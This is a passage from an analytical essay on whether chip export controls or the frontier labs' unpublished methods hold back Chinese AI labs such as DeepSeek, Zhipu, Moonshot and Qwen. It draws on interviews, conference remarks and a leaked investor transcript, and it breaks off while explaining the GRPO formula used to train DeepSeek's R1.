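# Whether chips or withheld knowledge hold back the AI labs that follow the leaders

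## What a follower lab needs and what is kept from it

Large language models are AI systems that write text and computer code by predicting what comes next, one fragment at a time. Building a good one takes compute, the computing power a company has for experiments, training and serving users. It also takes knowledge of how to turn compute into a capable model. Compute comes from specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. A few American companies have the most compute and knowledge, and they no longer publish how they make their best models. Since 2022 the US government has also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and in November 2026 it announced licences for large rentals of computing to Chinese clients, as The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports.

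Chinese labs are therefore short of both advanced chips and knowledge of the leaders' unpublished methods, and people disagree about which shortage matters more. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Others argue that the leaders' unpublished methods are the bigger advantage, and that everyone else would need years to rediscover them if the leaders managed to keep them secret.

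### The leaders and the labs behind them

A frontier lab is a developer whose best models are at or near the highest capability in the world at the time. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three at the end of 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A follower lab reaches a given level of capability after the frontier labs do, and its lag is the time in between.

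The main Chinese followers have varied origins. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and a team at the e-commerce company Alibaba builds the Qwen series. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, also trains its own models. Outside China, the best-known follower is Mistral, in Paris, which has drawn researchers from OpenAI and is not subject to the US rules on China. Most of these labs have released open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers set during training). But a lab can release the parameters and still say little about how it arrived at them.

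The gap between the follower labs and the leaders changes quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which gives those scores, also cites estimates that the lag is between three and nine months. Artificial Analysis had changed its method a few weeks earlier, and the Chinese models do slightly worse on the tests it added, so the new method may explain part of the drop.

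### From experiment to product

A lab runs experiments, does one large training run on broad data (pre-training), trains the result further to shape its skills and behaviour (post-training), and serves the finished model to users. Every stage needs both chips and knowledge, in different proportions.

Labs spend most of their research money on experiments. Before a lab commits to a large run, it trains many smaller models to see which changes help and whether they still help as the model grows. It also generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of a company's research spending on compute that went into the final runs behind its released models. For OpenAI in 2024 the share was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For the Chinese labs Z.ai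 and MiniMax it was 12.3% and 22.6%, both over twelve-month periods in 2024 and 2025.

A lab that knows what worked elsewhere can skip many experiments, so one would expect followers to spend a larger share of their money on final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax does, but Z.ai does not, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if the final runs for its video models are left out. Three companies with wide error bars are not enough to show whether followers generally fit this expectation. All three, however, spend most of the money on something other than the final run.

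Pre-training is a single job that occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips must exchange results constantly, so the links between them matter as well as their own speed. The H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, matches the H100's peak speed but has weaker memory and connections, so Denain and Wu assumed that labs get less than the usual share of peak speed out of it. Pre-training also requires knowing how to design the network, select and clean the data, choose the training settings, and keep the whole job running.

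Post-training is no longer a modest finishing step. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimates that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects that it will use 55% in late 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. These figures presumably include the experiments for each kind of training as well as the final runs, which would explain why they differ so much from Denain and Wu's. Much of the growth is in reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. This takes a lot of chips because each attempt means running the model. The knowledge lies in the tasks, the simulated workplaces where the model attempts them, and graders that a model cannot easily fool.

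Every answer to a user takes chip time, so a company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them between customers and research. Better model design can greatly reduce the hardware needed to serve users. DeepSeek's V2 model of May 2024 used a new form of attention, the part of the network that relates each word to the others, which needed 5–13% of the memory used by the common design. According to the introduction to Liang's interview, V2 cost one yuan per million tokens (word fragments) to run, about a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's cost.

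Leaders work at a much larger scale than followers at all four stages. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI, puts Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 at more than ten times that of MiniMax and Z.ai together. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

### Four kinds of withheld knowledge

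A follower lab lacks several kinds of knowledge, and a leading lab can keep some of them secret more easily than others.

The smallest piece of knowledge a follower needs is that something works, and a leader can hardly hide that while selling the product. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), in September 2024, and several other labs had their own within months. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one runner has done it, others know the effort is worthwhile.

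A recipe is the idea worked out in detail, including the network's design and size, the order of the steps, the settings, and the tricks that stop the training from going wrong. Getting from idea to recipe can be slow even for the inventor. The attention design in DeepSeek's V2 began as one young researcher's idea, and Liang said that a team formed to develop it spent months making it work. DeepSeek then published the design, which spared everyone else those months, but the leaders mostly do not publish their recipes.

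Secrecy about pre-training data matters less than secrecy about post-training data because, as Qian points out, Chinese and American labs largely train on the same, mostly Western, internet, though choosing and cleaning that material still takes skill. Post-training data is harder to get because the internet does not supply it, and somebody has to write the tasks, build the environments and check the answers. Labs guard both kinds of data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on how much they disclose and found that training data and training compute were among the subjects on which they disclosed least. Followers also scored low overall. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which release their models' parameters, averaged 30 out of 100 in a group with Meta, and Mistral was in a bottom group that averaged 15.

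The last thing a follower needs is the tacit skill of running very large training jobs, which people acquire by doing it and struggle to write down. OpenAI's engineers described some of this when they talked publicly about training GPT-4.5. According to a summary by Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for tracking such training, a rare bug in a basic addition routine produced wrong results without any error message, and the team took a long time to find it. No paper on GPT-4.5's design would have prepared a newcomer for that. Liang similarly says that the know-how his staff accumulate is what protects his own company. "There are no secrets in technology", he says, "but replication requires time and cost." A lab that stops publishing withholds recipes and descriptions of its data, but little tacit skill, because papers never conveyed that well.

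The leading labs began publishing less around 2022. The usual marker is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), in which the company declined to describe the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety. A month earlier, Jeff Dean, Google's longtime head of AI, had told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to the Washington Post report in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. ChatGPT had come out three months before that. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, according to Fortune (2026). By 2026 developers no longer disclosed training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of the largest systems, according to *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford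 HAI's yearly AI Index. Broader measures are less clear. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) shows the share of papers with a company author at five AI conferences falling after a peak between 2018 and 2021, but it counts all companies, not only the leaders. Wan and colleagues report that the average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. They changed the questions in 2025, and much of the 2024 rise came from companies that filed reports specially for their index.

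### What it means for a shortage to bind

A lab's binding constraint is the shortage whose easing would speed it up most, given everything else it has. Suppose that each large training run needs 1,000 chips and one experienced crew, and that extra chips can't make up for a missing crew. A lab with 3,000 chips and five crews can do three runs at once, leaving two crews idle. Chips are its binding constraint, because another 1,000 would allow a fourth run, while another crew would not.

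Now 4,000 more chips arrive. The lab has enough chips for seven runs but only enough crews for five, so it does five, and the last 2,000 chips add nothing. The statement "chips limit us" was true before the delivery but no longer is, even though the lab's knowledge has not changed. It applied only to the next few thousand chips and didn't show how far the lab would get with plenty of them.

The calculation is different when chips and knowledge can substitute for each other. Suppose a lab with 10,000 chips would need twelve months to train a certain model with the methods it knows, and that the work divides perfectly among chips. Doubling its chips would cut the time to six months, as would learning a secret method that halves the computation, and doing both would cut it to three. More of either input always helps, and which shortage holds the lab back more depends on how much of each it lacks.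 If export controls keep the lab from having five times as many chips, lifting them would cut the twelve months to 2.4, while the secret method would cut them only to six. If the leaders' methods are instead ten times as efficient and the lab could at best double its chips, secrecy slows it more. The lab's founder could attribute the twelve-month training time to a lack of chips while an American rival attributes the same delay to secrecy.

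Real labs are somewhere between these cases. Tacit skill is like the crew, because more chips do not fix a run that keeps failing. A recipe is like the method that halves the computation. A lab with enough chips can also make up for missing knowledge by testing its way to a method that others keep secret. Knowledge can replace chips only up to a point. Epoch AI guesses, on what it calls pretty limited evidence, that copying methods and training on the leaders' outputs (distillation) would shrink a tenfold gap in compute several-fold without closing it. Even a follower that learned a new method on the day of its release would still have to do a new training run, which the essay takes to last three months for illustration.

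### Slowing a follower and slowing the frontier

If the frontier labs reach some capability in January and a follower reaches it in July, the lag is six months. Chip controls on the follower's country might delay the follower to October without changing the leaders' date, which would lengthen the lag to nine months.

Secrecy can also slow the leaders, because they learn from published research. Epoch AI notes that the big labs still follow the academic literature and can copy smaller rivals, particularly those with open models. If every lab stopped publishing, each leader would have to rediscover what the others had found, and might reach in April a capability it would otherwise have reached in January. If the follower's date also slipped, from July to October, the lag would still be six months, and measuring only the lag would miss the three-month delay for everyone.

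Some people want followers to lag further behind so that the leading labs can slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow their own AI development only by as much as their lead over China, because if they slowed any more, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. Qian heard the same case from several people on a visit to Washington and asked them how large a lead would be enough, but got no clear answer.

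## What Chinese lab leaders say holds them back

Between 2024 and 2026, the heads of China's leading labs explained several times why they trail American labs, in interviews, at a conference, and at a private meeting whose transcript leaked. Nearly all named chips, and most also named something else, such as data, time or an unwillingness to take risks. DeepSeek's founder gave several different answers within one meeting.

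### Liang Wenfeng's interview of July 2024

Liang was speaking to Waves, an offshoot of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, when he said that DeepSeek's problem was chip bans, not money. The interviewer had asked whether he planned to raise money, since High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, was reportedly preparing to float the lab on the stock market. Liang said he had no such plans in the short term. He was therefore ranking chips above money, and nobody had asked him to compare chips with know-how.

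Elsewhere in the interview, which ChinaTalk translated, Liang did estimate how far Chinese labs trailed in know-how. Most Chinese companies were then copying the design of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. He thought that design was two generations behind the international frontier, both in training efficiency and in the cost of serving users. Comparing China's best methods with the world's best, he guessed that weaker network design and weaker control of the training process might force a Chinese lab to use twice as much compute for the same result. Less efficient use of data might double the compute again.

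The two doublings combine to a compute multiplier of four. A compute multiplier is how many times more compute a lab would need to get the same result without a given method. By Liang's estimate, a Chinese lab needs 10,000 chips for a job that a leader does with 2,500, so learning the leaders' methods would help it on that job as much as getting 30,000 more chips. That is a large knowledge gap, and the estimate comes from Liang, who said that chip bans were the problem. The estimate is rough, since Liang said "might" and "may" and had no good way to check it. OpenAI and Google had already stopped publishing the methods he was comparing his own with.

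He said that the advantages of keeping a technology closed are temporary, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. But he gave Nvidia as an example of how long copying can take. Although Nvidia's chips contain no secrets in theory, a newcomer has to build a team from nothing and then catch up with a next generation that is already on its way, so in practice Nvidia's lead stays wide. If the same holds for AI models, a follower without the leaders' methods will be delayed by the time it takes to build the skill.

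When Waves asked whether Chinese companies could afford to innovate, Liang pointed to the profits of Tencent and of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. He said China lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. After ChatGPT came out, he said, Chinese investors and big companies thought the gap was too wide and turned to applications instead. Here he was explaining why new ideas seldom came from China, while his remark about chips was about what his own company could not buy, so the two do not conflict. DeepSeek's researchers had enough compute for small trials, at least, because anyone with an idea could use the training cluster without asking permission.

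Zhang Ping'an, the chief executive of Huawei Cloud, disagreed about how much the chips matter. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, apparently that same summer, he accepted that China must develop AI with limited computing power, but told his audience to discard the idea that it needs the most advanced chips to lead. Geopolitechs' *CEO of Huawei Cloud* has the text. He proposed moving work from phones and other devices into data centres, where China's fast networks and plentiful electricity would help, and linking many processors so closely that they share the work. As evidence, he said Huawei's cloud could train a model with a trillion parameters for 40 days without interruption. Engineers regularly save the model's state during such a run so that a failure does not destroy the work. He said this took ten minutes on Huawei's cloud, against one to two hours elsewhere.

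Steady runs on weaker chips are an achievement, and they take tacit skill that can't be learned from papers. But a model can train for 40 days without a fault and still be mediocre, and Zhang Ping'an offered no comparison with American models. Much of his speech was about phones and cameras, and his company sells the chips and cloud service he was recommending.

### The Beijing summit of January 2026

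On 10 January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next, after artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. The speakers included Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu; Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot; Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models; and, by video, Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI and become principal AI researcher at Tencent. DeepSeek sent nobody. Two separate English versions of the discussion, ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), agree on the points that matter here.

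The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin answered 20%, which he called very optimistic. He first pointed to compute, saying that America may have ten to a hundred times as much as China. He added that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation of models, while delivery to customers took up the vast majority of his own company's.

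Having to use most of a smaller supply of compute for customers widens the gap in research. Suppose an American lab has 100 units of compute and spends half of them on research, while a Chinese lab has 10 units and needs 8 of them for customers, leaving 2 for research. The American lab then has 10 times as much compute overall, but 25 times as much for research. Lin's team was already short of compute in Qwen's early days, when it tested ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it could not run every experiment on one with 7 billion.

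He also described a failure unrelated to American policy. In 2021, a year before the US restrictions, Alibaba's chip designers asked him whether AI models would still be transformers, the network design behind almost all large language models, in three years' time. A chip takes about that long to bring out. Lin did not want to commit himself and joked that he did not know whether he would still be at Alibaba by then. The two teams also barely understood each other's work. Models stayed transformers, and Lin regrets not pushing the project. He also thought that rich Americans would fund risky ventures that rich Chinese would avoid, and gave the example of early electric cars, which attracted investors despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents.

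Yao thought a shortage of people who will take very risky bets on new approaches mattered more than hardware or Chinese businesses being less willing to pay for AI. He did list hardware among the conditions for China to lead, in particular lithography, the step in chip-making that prints circuits onto silicon, and the software that makes Chinese chips usable. But he said only that compute might turn out to be the bottleneck. Pre-training is hard, but a Chinese team is confident of figuring it out within a few months because others have proved that it works. Chinese researchers tend to avoid problems that nobody has solved yet, such as how to give a model long-term memory or continual learning, the ability to go on learning after its training ends.

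This apparent timidity may come partly from the shortage Lin described. A team that spends most of its chips on customers has few left for experiments that will probably fail, so it picks safe ones. Yao instead attributed it to a preference for certainty and to experience that takes time to build up. He said OpenAI started in 2022 and Chinese labs in 2023, so much of the difference could be that missing year. If he is right, more chips would help Chinese labs follow faster but do less to make them go first.

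Tang said that the gap with America might still be widening, "because American large models are mostly still closed-source". He may have meant that the leaders' secrecy keeps Chinese labs from learning, which would support the view that withheld knowledge matters. Or he may have meant that Chinese models look strong because people compare them with other open models, while the best American models are closed and left out of the comparison. His next remark, that Chinese labs were playing in open source to make themselves feel good, fits the second meaning better. Later he acknowledged a gap in research, especially in companies' AI labs, and asked the government for an environment in which people like Lin could spend less time on deliveries. He intended to keep scaling up his models, but he called scaling the dumbest way to raise intelligence and wanted labs to measure the gain from each extra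 unit of investment.

ChinaTalk only summarises Yang's talk, but the summary is technical and contains no complaint about chips. It is mostly about doing more with the same resources. Moonshot got twice as much out of each token by using Muon, a different rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Liang had guessed in 2024 that the whole gap in data efficiency was that large, so a Chinese lab could evidently close at least one gap of that size through its own work.

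### What Liang told his investors in May 2026

In late May 2026 DeepSeek closed its first round of outside funding. It raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Shortly before the round closed, Liang spent nearly four hours online with the investors. A transcript of the meeting began to circulate on the Chinese internet in late July, and it contains the most sweeping version of the claim that a shortage of chips holds Chinese labs back.

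The transcript is probably genuine in substance but unreliable in detail. ChainCatcher, a Chinese news site, had described the meeting before the text leaked. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, a report for the newspaper National Business Daily, write that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the contents. DeepSeek did not answer their questions, and neither the company nor Liang had confirmed the text when it came out. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), which reproduces the document on the business site Huxiu, carries a warning that software transcribed the audio and an AI tidied the result, that the text does not separate the speakers, that nobody at the site had checked it against the recording, and that names and numbers may be wrong. Errors are easy to find. In one translation, the same DeepSeek project appears as "MILES" in a question and "MIS" in the answer. One short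 description of the document on Huxiu attributes a stock of chips to all of China, while the summary below it attributes the same stock to DeepSeek alone.

Liang's best-known sentence from the meeting, in Zhang's English, is that all the differences in talent, model capabilities and applications "can be attributed to differences in computing power resources". In the Chinese text that 李 and 温 print, he says more softly that "we might take the view" that all the differences "we see" come down to compute. A Reuters report in The Standard, *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, paraphrases him as saying that the main gap is access to resources rather than technical know-how. In the sentence itself, Liang does not mention methods that the leaders keep to themselves.

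He also treats a lack of know-how as a result of limited compute. According to the summary on Huxiu, he thinks Chinese researchers are behind because they have had fewer chips and so fewer chances to run experiments. This is plausible, since people learn to run large training jobs by running them. But the claim is hard to refute, because almost any missing skill can be blamed on a past shortage of chips. Even if he is right, more chips would not necessarily close the gap at once. A lab that has too few experienced people because it lacked chips would still have to train them after the chips arrived.

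Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. He also compared DeepSeek's compute with the leaders', but accounts of the comparison differ. In Zhang's version, DeepSeek had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of the leaders' compute, which describes what it used. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest of quotations from the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes DeepSeek as chasing the Americans with a twentieth of the compute, which could mean either what it used or what it owns. If it means what DeepSeek owns, each leader has the equivalent of some 400,000 H-series chips. The summary on Huxiu puts the difference at one order of magnitude, or about tenfold. The unit is also vague, because the H series includes both the H100 and weaker versions that Nvidia made for China.

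The stock of 20,000 also seems to conflict with an older guess. In late 2024, when ChinaTalk published its translation of the Waves interview, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thought DeepSeek could use more than 50,000 chips of the same generation through High-Flyer's clusters. He may have guessed too high, or Liang may have counted only the lab's own chips.

The reports disagree on the lag as well. Zhang and 凤凰网科技 both give 12 to 18 months, and Zhang reports that DeepSeek hopes to cut this to between three and six. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026), in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, gives six to 18 months for China's whole AI industry. The lag that a twentieth of the compute would produce depends on how quickly the leaders' compute and methods are improving.

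Liang's most concrete example was model size. He said the largest models in the world have about 800 billion active parameters, the ones a model uses to produce each word or word fragment, while the largest Chinese models have a few tens of billions. A model with ten times as many active parameters takes about ten times as much computation to train on the same text and to run for users. Liang estimated that training a model as large as the biggest ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950, not counting chips for research. OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* (2026), a Spanish news report, points out that he did not say how he arrived at those numbers. The 800 billion figure is also an outsider's estimate, since the leading labs do not disclose the size of their models.

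He added that DeepSeek could not afford such a model even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. That is a little odd, because it would be 1 million yuan, or $148,000, for each of the 50,000 Nvidia chips, which is probably more than they would cost at ordinary prices. He may have been including the cost of experiments and of serving the model afterwards, or using the prices that Chinese buyers actually pay. Money had become a problem for him, though he had said in 2024 that it never was.

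His strongest testimony is about how DeepSeek chooses the size of its models. According to 李 and 温, he said that his lab trains models of a given size because that is all its resources allow, and that it has never had the chance to find out where scaling stops helping. A lab that sizes its main training run by the number of chips it has is short of chips for that run, even if it also lacks other things.

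DeepSeek's published numbers support the same conclusion. According to OKdiario's summary of the V3 technical report, the final training run took almost 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. The 20,000 chips that Liang claimed in 2026 could finish that run in less than a week if the work divided perfectly. DeepSeek put the cost at about $5.6 million, which it acknowledges leaves out earlier research and other experiments. That work usually takes most of a lab's research compute, so the low figure isn't evidence that a lab can do without large numbers of chips.

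### Data, ideas and people

Liang's answers about post-training later in the meeting do not fit the claim that everything comes down to compute. The Low Down (2026), a newsletter from the research firm Momentum Works, translated this part of the transcript. One investor asked whether DeepSeek would spend more on post-training after the fundraising, given the huge sums that Anthropic and OpenAI put into it. Liang replied that the gap lay mainly in high-quality data labelling, in which skilled people write or mark the examples a model learns from. He said the bottleneck was time, because American labs had started earlier, with more capital and more chips, while Chinese labs had been at it for only about half a year. DeepSeek already had enough money to expand as fast as possible, he said, and neither money nor chips limited its pace. He expected Chinese labs to have the problem largely under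 control within a year.

Two questions earlier he had blamed a lack of money. He said that high-end labelling costs as much in China as in America and that DeepSeek could not afford it on the American scale, so it was labelling the cheaper data first. About half of its core researchers were working on this, and he said that solving the AI problem at this stage comes down to labelling data.

Liang never settled whether time or money was the obstacle to labelling data, but did not name chips in either answer. A lab could receive 100,000 chips tomorrow and still need months to produce the labelled data. Chips do matter indirectly, since Liang counted the Americans' larger supply among their early advantages.

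Liang contradicted Lin on exploratory research. Lin had said that deliveries left too few chips for research on new approaches. When an investor asked Liang how he divides resources between an unsolved problem such as continual learning and a safer project, he said that there was nothing to divide. He said that free exploration of the kind that led to models that reason step by step needs ideas and very few chips, and compared it to a lucky dip open to anyone. The two men may have meant different stages of the same work. Trying an idea on a small model takes little compute, but proving that it still works on a large one can take a great deal. DeepSeek also had far fewer customers to look after than Alibaba Cloud, or at least cared less about finding new ones.

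Liang saw a problem in how China uses the chips it has. He said America has perhaps three companies building the most capable models, while China has far too many, all doing much the same thing with a share of the country's resources. He expected only three or four to remain in real competition. If he is right, Chinese labs could ease their chip shortage by merging, though by Lin's estimate their combined compute would still be a fraction of America's.

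He was relaxed about the supply of talent. He said shortages of skilled people are temporary in any young industry, and recalled that China was once short of pilots, who also take a long time to train, until it trained more. But he was worried about losing his own staff. According to the summary on Huxiu, the one interest he refuses to compromise on is keeping his team together, and the new funding had greatly reduced the danger that people would leave. In 2024 he had already said that his staff's know-how is what protects DeepSeek. So DeepSeek's first outside money was partly meant to protect knowledge that exists only in the heads of a few hundred people, which would be a strange priority if compute explained every difference between labs.

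### Reasons to doubt the witnesses

A founder who talks to investors has a reason to blame chips, because money and time can fix a chip shortage, whereas a rival's secrets are harder to buy. Liang's incentive to do so was probably weaker than usual. According to ChainCatcher, DeepSeek had mostly chosen its investors before the meeting. Liang was putting in 40% of the money himself, and he told the others that the whole sum would not pay for a model of the largest size, something unlikely to win over investors. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* presents him as an odd figure among China's technology leaders, whose reasons for giving his lab's work away have long puzzled observers. He was also speaking in private, so he had less need to tailor his words to Washington or Beijing than he would at a press conference.

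Political and business interests make these public statements harder to judge. A Chinese executive who says that chip bans hurt gives American supporters of the bans an argument for keeping them, so he gains little in Washington by saying it. At home, the same statement supports requests for money and for Chinese chips. The moderator at AGI-Next closed the panel by calling for more compute and capital for Chinese AI, and Tang asked for the government's help. Zhang Ping'an's optimism also suits Huawei's interests. Tang's warning about a widening gap, however, came just after Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong, when a cheerful message would have suited the company better. That timing is a reason to give his warning more weight.

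DeepSeek has another reason not to overstate how many Nvidia chips it owns, even to friendly investors. The US government has held off on putting it on a trade blacklist, along with more than 100 other companies that officials have flagged as security risks, according to the Reuters report in The Standard.

A more basic problem is that labs can't report a lack of methods they don't know exist. Researchers notice a chip shortage at once because their experiments wait in a queue. But if a rival has kept a method secret, a lab's training run might take twice as long as necessary, and its engineers would assume that was normal and ask for more chips. Liang could say in 2024 that China's methods might be four times less efficient because he was comparing results with what he believed the leaders spent, but he could not have said which methods were missing. His 2026 claim covers only the differences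 that "we see".

This problem affects Yao less because he worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent. He thought a Chinese team could reproduce a proven method such as pre-training within months, which suggests that secrecy about recipes delays followers by months rather than years. But he was talking about a method whose outline everyone already knew, and a former employee's knowledge of a lab goes out of date.

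## The argument that secrecy costs followers years

Yao thought a Chinese team could reproduce a proven method within months, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, thought the leaders' secrets could keep China years behind if the leaders kept them. He argued this in June 2024 in Situational Awareness, a book-length series of essays that forecasts artificial general intelligence by about 2027. He was launching an investment firm built on the same forecasts, so he stood to gain if people believed them.

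### Aschenbrenner's case

Aschenbrenner starts from an estimate that better methods cut the compute a lab needs for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2, each year. A lab that needed 10,000 chips for some result one year would need about 3,200 a year later, 1,000 after two years and 100 after four. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", which means changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as working through a problem before answering.

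Until about 2022, followers got most of these gains from research the leading labs published. His examples include the Chinchilla study, on how much text a model of a given size should train on, and mixture-of-experts designs, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. He thought China and the open-weight developers had good models in 2024 because they could build on this work. But the leading labs had since stopped publishing, and he considered university research "surprisingly irrelevant" at the frontier. He therefore expected "far more divergence ahead" between labs, between countries, and between closed and open models.

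He also thought the labs were about to run out of text. Once a model has trained on most of the useful internet, more chips add little, so the labs need a new way to make models learn. He pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which first imitated human games and then improved by playing against itself. He expected American labs to find an equivalent for language models, probably through reinforcement learning, and thought that without it Chinese labs would be "stuck at the data wall". If he is right, a lab that reaches that point cannot make up for missing knowledge with more chips.

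Aschenbrenner concludes that American labs would by default be years ahead, and that their secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times the compute. He guesses that export controls, by comparison, raise the cost of compute for Chinese labs perhaps threefold.

Aschenbrenner's figure of 10 to 100 times follows from the lead he assumes. At his rate of progress, a two-year lead is worth ten times the compute, a three-year lead about 30 times, and a four-year lead 100 times. He gave matching numbers in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel from the same month. But the gap widens this fast only if the follower makes no discoveries of its own. If it improves its methods half as fast as the leader, a tenfold gap takes four years to open and a hundredfold gap takes eight. A month after the essays came out, Liang guessed that China's methods might need four times as much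 compute as the world's best. At Aschenbrenner's rate, that is about 14 months of progress.

Aschenbrenner probably set the value of chip controls too low. His threefold figure, equal to about one year of progress in methods, covers only the price of compute. The controls also limit how many chips a Chinese lab can get at any price, and in 2026 Liang put DeepSeek's compute at about a twentieth of the leaders'. A lack of money explains part of that gap, but a twentyfold shortage is within the range Aschenbrenner gave for the value of secrets.

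His forecast depends on the secrets staying secret, and he did not expect them to. He described security at the labs as no better than a startup's, with thousands of people able to see the most important methods, and predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. If a Chinese lab caught up, that would therefore count against his forecast if the lab had worked out the methods itself, but not if it had stolen them.

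He did think labs could keep secrets if they tried. Employees of trading firms had told him they could give away their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet these firms keep their edge for years. But an AI lab's competitors can use its product all day, while a trading firm's competitors see only its profits.

His other example comes from the race to build the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and after much argument agreed not to publish. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded it would not work. With no published result to reveal the error, the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers the mistake that doomed it. Secrecy worked because the Germans had no sign that graphite would work, such as a working graphite reactor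 they could buy.

### Parallel invention

Patel doubted that secrecy would hold a competitor back for long. He asked why China would find the new method so hard to work out if it was simple enough to write on the back of a napkin. Aschenbrenner divided the knowledge into the basic approach, which is quick to explain, the many details that make it work, and the engineering skill behind very large training runs. He expected China to pick up the engineering. When Patel asked why China could do that but not get reinforcement learning to work, Aschenbrenner said he didn't know and told the story about graphite.

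Patel answered that inventors often come up with the same invention at about the same time, because earlier discoveries make the next step obvious. Several people invented the light bulb, for instance. Aschenbrenner insisted that if the labs locked down their secrets, America's better scientists would give the country a two-year lead. He added that even six months would matter greatly, because he expects AI to start speeding up AI research.

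Liang thinks secrecy gives a temporary advantage that can still last for years, a view that falls between theirs. Yao and Epoch AI expect followers to need only months to catch up.

### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

OpenAI's release of o1-preview, the first version of its reasoning model o1, provided a test of this argument in September 2024. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning and that more thinking time improved the answers. It did not publish the training method, and it showed users only a summary of the raw chain of thought, the model's full working on a problem. The method was very close to the breakthrough that Aschenbrenner wanted to keep from China.

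The basic idea was hardly a secret even before that. In the June interview, Aschenbrenner had said that models needed to learn to make plans and notice their own mistakes, that everyone was working on reinforcement learning for this, and that it might take six months to three years. The release of o1-preview removed the doubt about whether the idea would work, though OpenAI still had the details to itself. Competitors also learned roughly how large the gain would be, which helps a lab decide how many people and chips to commit.

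DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, about four months later, with its parameters and a paper on how it had trained the model.

### What DeepSeek had to work out

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail how DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero. It started from the pre-trained version of V3, before any post-training. Labs usually begin post-training by showing the model good answers, many of them written by people. DeepSeek's researchers skipped this step because they suspected that copying human solutions would keep the model from finding better ones. They gave it questions whose answers a program could check, such as competition maths and coding problems, and told it to reason before answering. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for following this format, but did not reward or penalise the content of its reasoning.

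The model attempted each question 16 times. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compared each attempt with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

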